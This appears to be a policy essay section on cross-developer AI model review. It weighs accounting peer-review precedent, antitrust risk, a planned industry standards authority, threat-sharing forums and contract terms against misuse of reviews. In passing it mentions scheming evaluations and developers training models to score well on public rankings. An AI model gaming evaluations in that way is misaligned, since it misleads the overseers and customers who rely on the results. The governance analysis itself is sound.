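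Accounting firms' reviews of each other failed in the most conspicuous case. Deloitte & Touche gave Arthur Andersen a clean report around the time that Enron, Andersen's client, collapsed. In 2002, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, whose inspectors replaced rival firms as reviewers of public-company audits.

The board's inspectors told clients less than peer reviewers had, but they seem to have improved audits. *Auditing the Auditors* (Lennox and Pittman, 2010) found that clients did not respond to the board's reports as they had to peer reviews. The board gives no overall grade, and it keeps criticism of a firm's quality controls private if the firm fixes the problem within a year. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared foreign auditors whose governments let the inspectors in with those whose governments did not. Auditors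 open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might not survive and to report weaknesses in its financial controls.

For AI, this suggests that a public inspector could do more to change developers' behaviour, but should publish clearer verdicts than the accounting board does. The evidence is limited because Hilary and Lennox measured what clients believed, and clients don't always want a strict auditor. Many of the audit firms were small, and the profession had hundreds of possible reviewers and detailed standards to apply. Reviewing a rival's audit files also doesn't let a firm copy the rival, whereas an AI reviewer works directly with the rival's product.

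Developers could borrow the accountants' rule that a firm could not review the firm that had last reviewed it. An exchange between only OpenAI and Anthropic would break that rule from the start.

### Competition law

American antitrust law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrict competition. A deal to test each other's models and report flaws should be fairly easy to defend, and the two companies carried out the 2025 exercise without an exemption. A promise to delay a launch until a rival is satisfied would be riskier, because it could look like an agreement to limit what customers can buy.

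In September 2026, paying subscribers filed an antitrust class action, according to SBS's *오픈AI-앤트로픽, '서로 AI 모델 검증' 협약 추진*. They objected to Dario Amodei's essay calling for the industry to cooperate on slowing AI development, and to Sam Altman and Elon Musk's support for it. Because the allegation concerns the pace of development, a ruling might not affect cross-testing, but company lawyers may still become more cautious about any contact between rivals.

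The companies disagree about whether they need an antitrust waiver. Amodei asked for a narrow one, while OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, saw no need for it and pointed to airlines, which have long helped each other on safety. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that ask for exemptions while lobbying for new rules, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). He warned that people could see this as "moat digging", an attempt to keep competitors out.

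Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a limited exemption. Claims Journal reports that it would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. The exemption would probably cover many findings from a competitor's review, but it may not cover an agreement to act on them together. In September, Congress looked unlikely to pass any AI law before the end of the year.

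Guidance from regulators could well be enough for testing, without a new law. Regulators could explain which findings companies may exchange, while companies would keep their release decisions separate and gain no general right to coordinate.

Musk's September proposal raises further difficulties because it would include Chinese developers. They would gain access to unreleased American models at a time when senators want American companies to warn each other about Chinese attempts to copy their models. *Musk calls for cooperation between US, China AI labs* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that the two governments were unlikely to reach a sweeping AI deal at their leaders' meeting that month.

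### A shared standards body

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, an organisation that would set common rules. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September 2026 that they hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. It does not appear to have launched by early December.

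*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the planned standards authority is modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. The resemblance is limited, because brokers who deal with the public generally have to join FINRA, and a federal agency supervises it. The AI companies could leave a body they had founded voluntarily, unless a law or contract prevented this.

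According to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the planned organisation would support outside testing before deployment, write rules for reporting incidents, define how companies should carry out their voluntary commitments, and accredit auditors. The planners had not decided whether it would test models itself. Some wanted it to supplement the government's testing centre, which they thought might lack the resources to test frontier models.

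Accreditation would fill one of the gaps in the White House accord, and common reporting rules would make it harder for a company to gain by hiding an incident. But the companies being assessed would decide who may assess them. The planners' list of possible scientific advisers included METR's founder, Beth Barnes, though they had not yet approached everyone on it. If Barnes joined, METR would have a tie to an organisation run by the companies METR evaluates.

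Smaller developers also have reason to worry. 李 reports that Meta and many makers of open models would probably fall outside the first round of assessments, but might have to meet the standards later if their models became capable enough. They could then face rules their largest competitors wrote. Some people in the industry fear that the new body would exclude competitors, especially makers of open models, from setting the standards.

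### Sharing warnings and comparing models from outside

Developers can help each other without sharing access to their models. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, exchange information about vulnerabilities and threats. An attack that works on one company's model may work on another's, so a warning can help a rival that never sees the first model. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that the members do not share unreleased models and that Musk's company does not belong. Each member chooses what to report, so the exchange provides no check on a company that withholds information.

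A neutral organisation can instead compare released models. Developers then don't have to trust a rival, and customers get the kind of direct comparison that METR has avoided to keep good relations with the companies.

Such comparisons also have weaknesses. As with OpenAI's scheming averages, a single scenario can account for a small difference between two models. Developers may train their models to do well on a public ranking, and a tester that sells services to developers has a reason to please them. Most importantly, tests of released models come too late to influence the decision to release them.

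### Terms that would make competitor review safer

A contractual penalty can reduce how much patience the repeated game requires. Suppose a company must pay a penalty of 5 if someone proves that it misused a review. With *δ* at 0.57, it then risks losing 5 + 2.7 = 7.7 to gain 5, so honesty is the better choice if the chance of detection is at least about 65%. Without the penalty, even certain detection would not be enough to deter misuse.

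Smaller and more frequent reviews would help too. If the companies replaced one yearly review with four, each offering a quarter of the benefit and of the gain from misuse, a company with the same outlook would risk losing future benefits of about 3.3 for a gain of 1.25. But some secrets can't be divided this way, since a rival may learn all it needs from seeing a filter's rules once.

Other terms could deal with particular dangers:

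| Danger | Possible term | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Selective publicity | Companies choose the main tests in advance, run them on their own models too, and publish all the results together | Testers have less freedom to follow up a surprise |
| Copying | Reviewers work on the tested company's servers, and a neutral party keeps the transcripts | Both companies have to trust that party |
| Leaks to product teams | Reviewers do no product work for a fixed period afterwards | Companies lose the use of scarce staff |
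| Leniency | No company reviews its last reviewer, and outsiders repeat a random sample of tests | At least three developers have to take part |
| Buried or exaggerated warnings | A serious warning goes to the company and a government tester at the same time, with the evidence | The company can't avoid a record of what it knew |

Existing proposals contain only some of these terms. In 2025, both companies also tested their own models and exchanged results before publication, but each chose its own tests. The uncompleted 2026 agreement would have been legally binding and included a promise not to keep the other company's data, though having a neutral party keep the transcripts would also preserve the records needed to check a result. Of the three, only Musk's plan would let a rival find a flaw before customers get the model, but it would also expose the most valuable secrets.

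Finding a neutral party may be the hardest part. Suleyman told Herrera that developers had discussed embedded evaluators for years without settling who could do the job or how it would work in practice. A government tester such as UK AISI is an obvious candidate, since it doesn't sell models and already handles unreleased ones. Developers could lend it their private tests, and it could run them on competitors' models without giving any rival access. It would need time to learn unfamiliar tests and would have to watch for developers that lend only the tests their own models pass.
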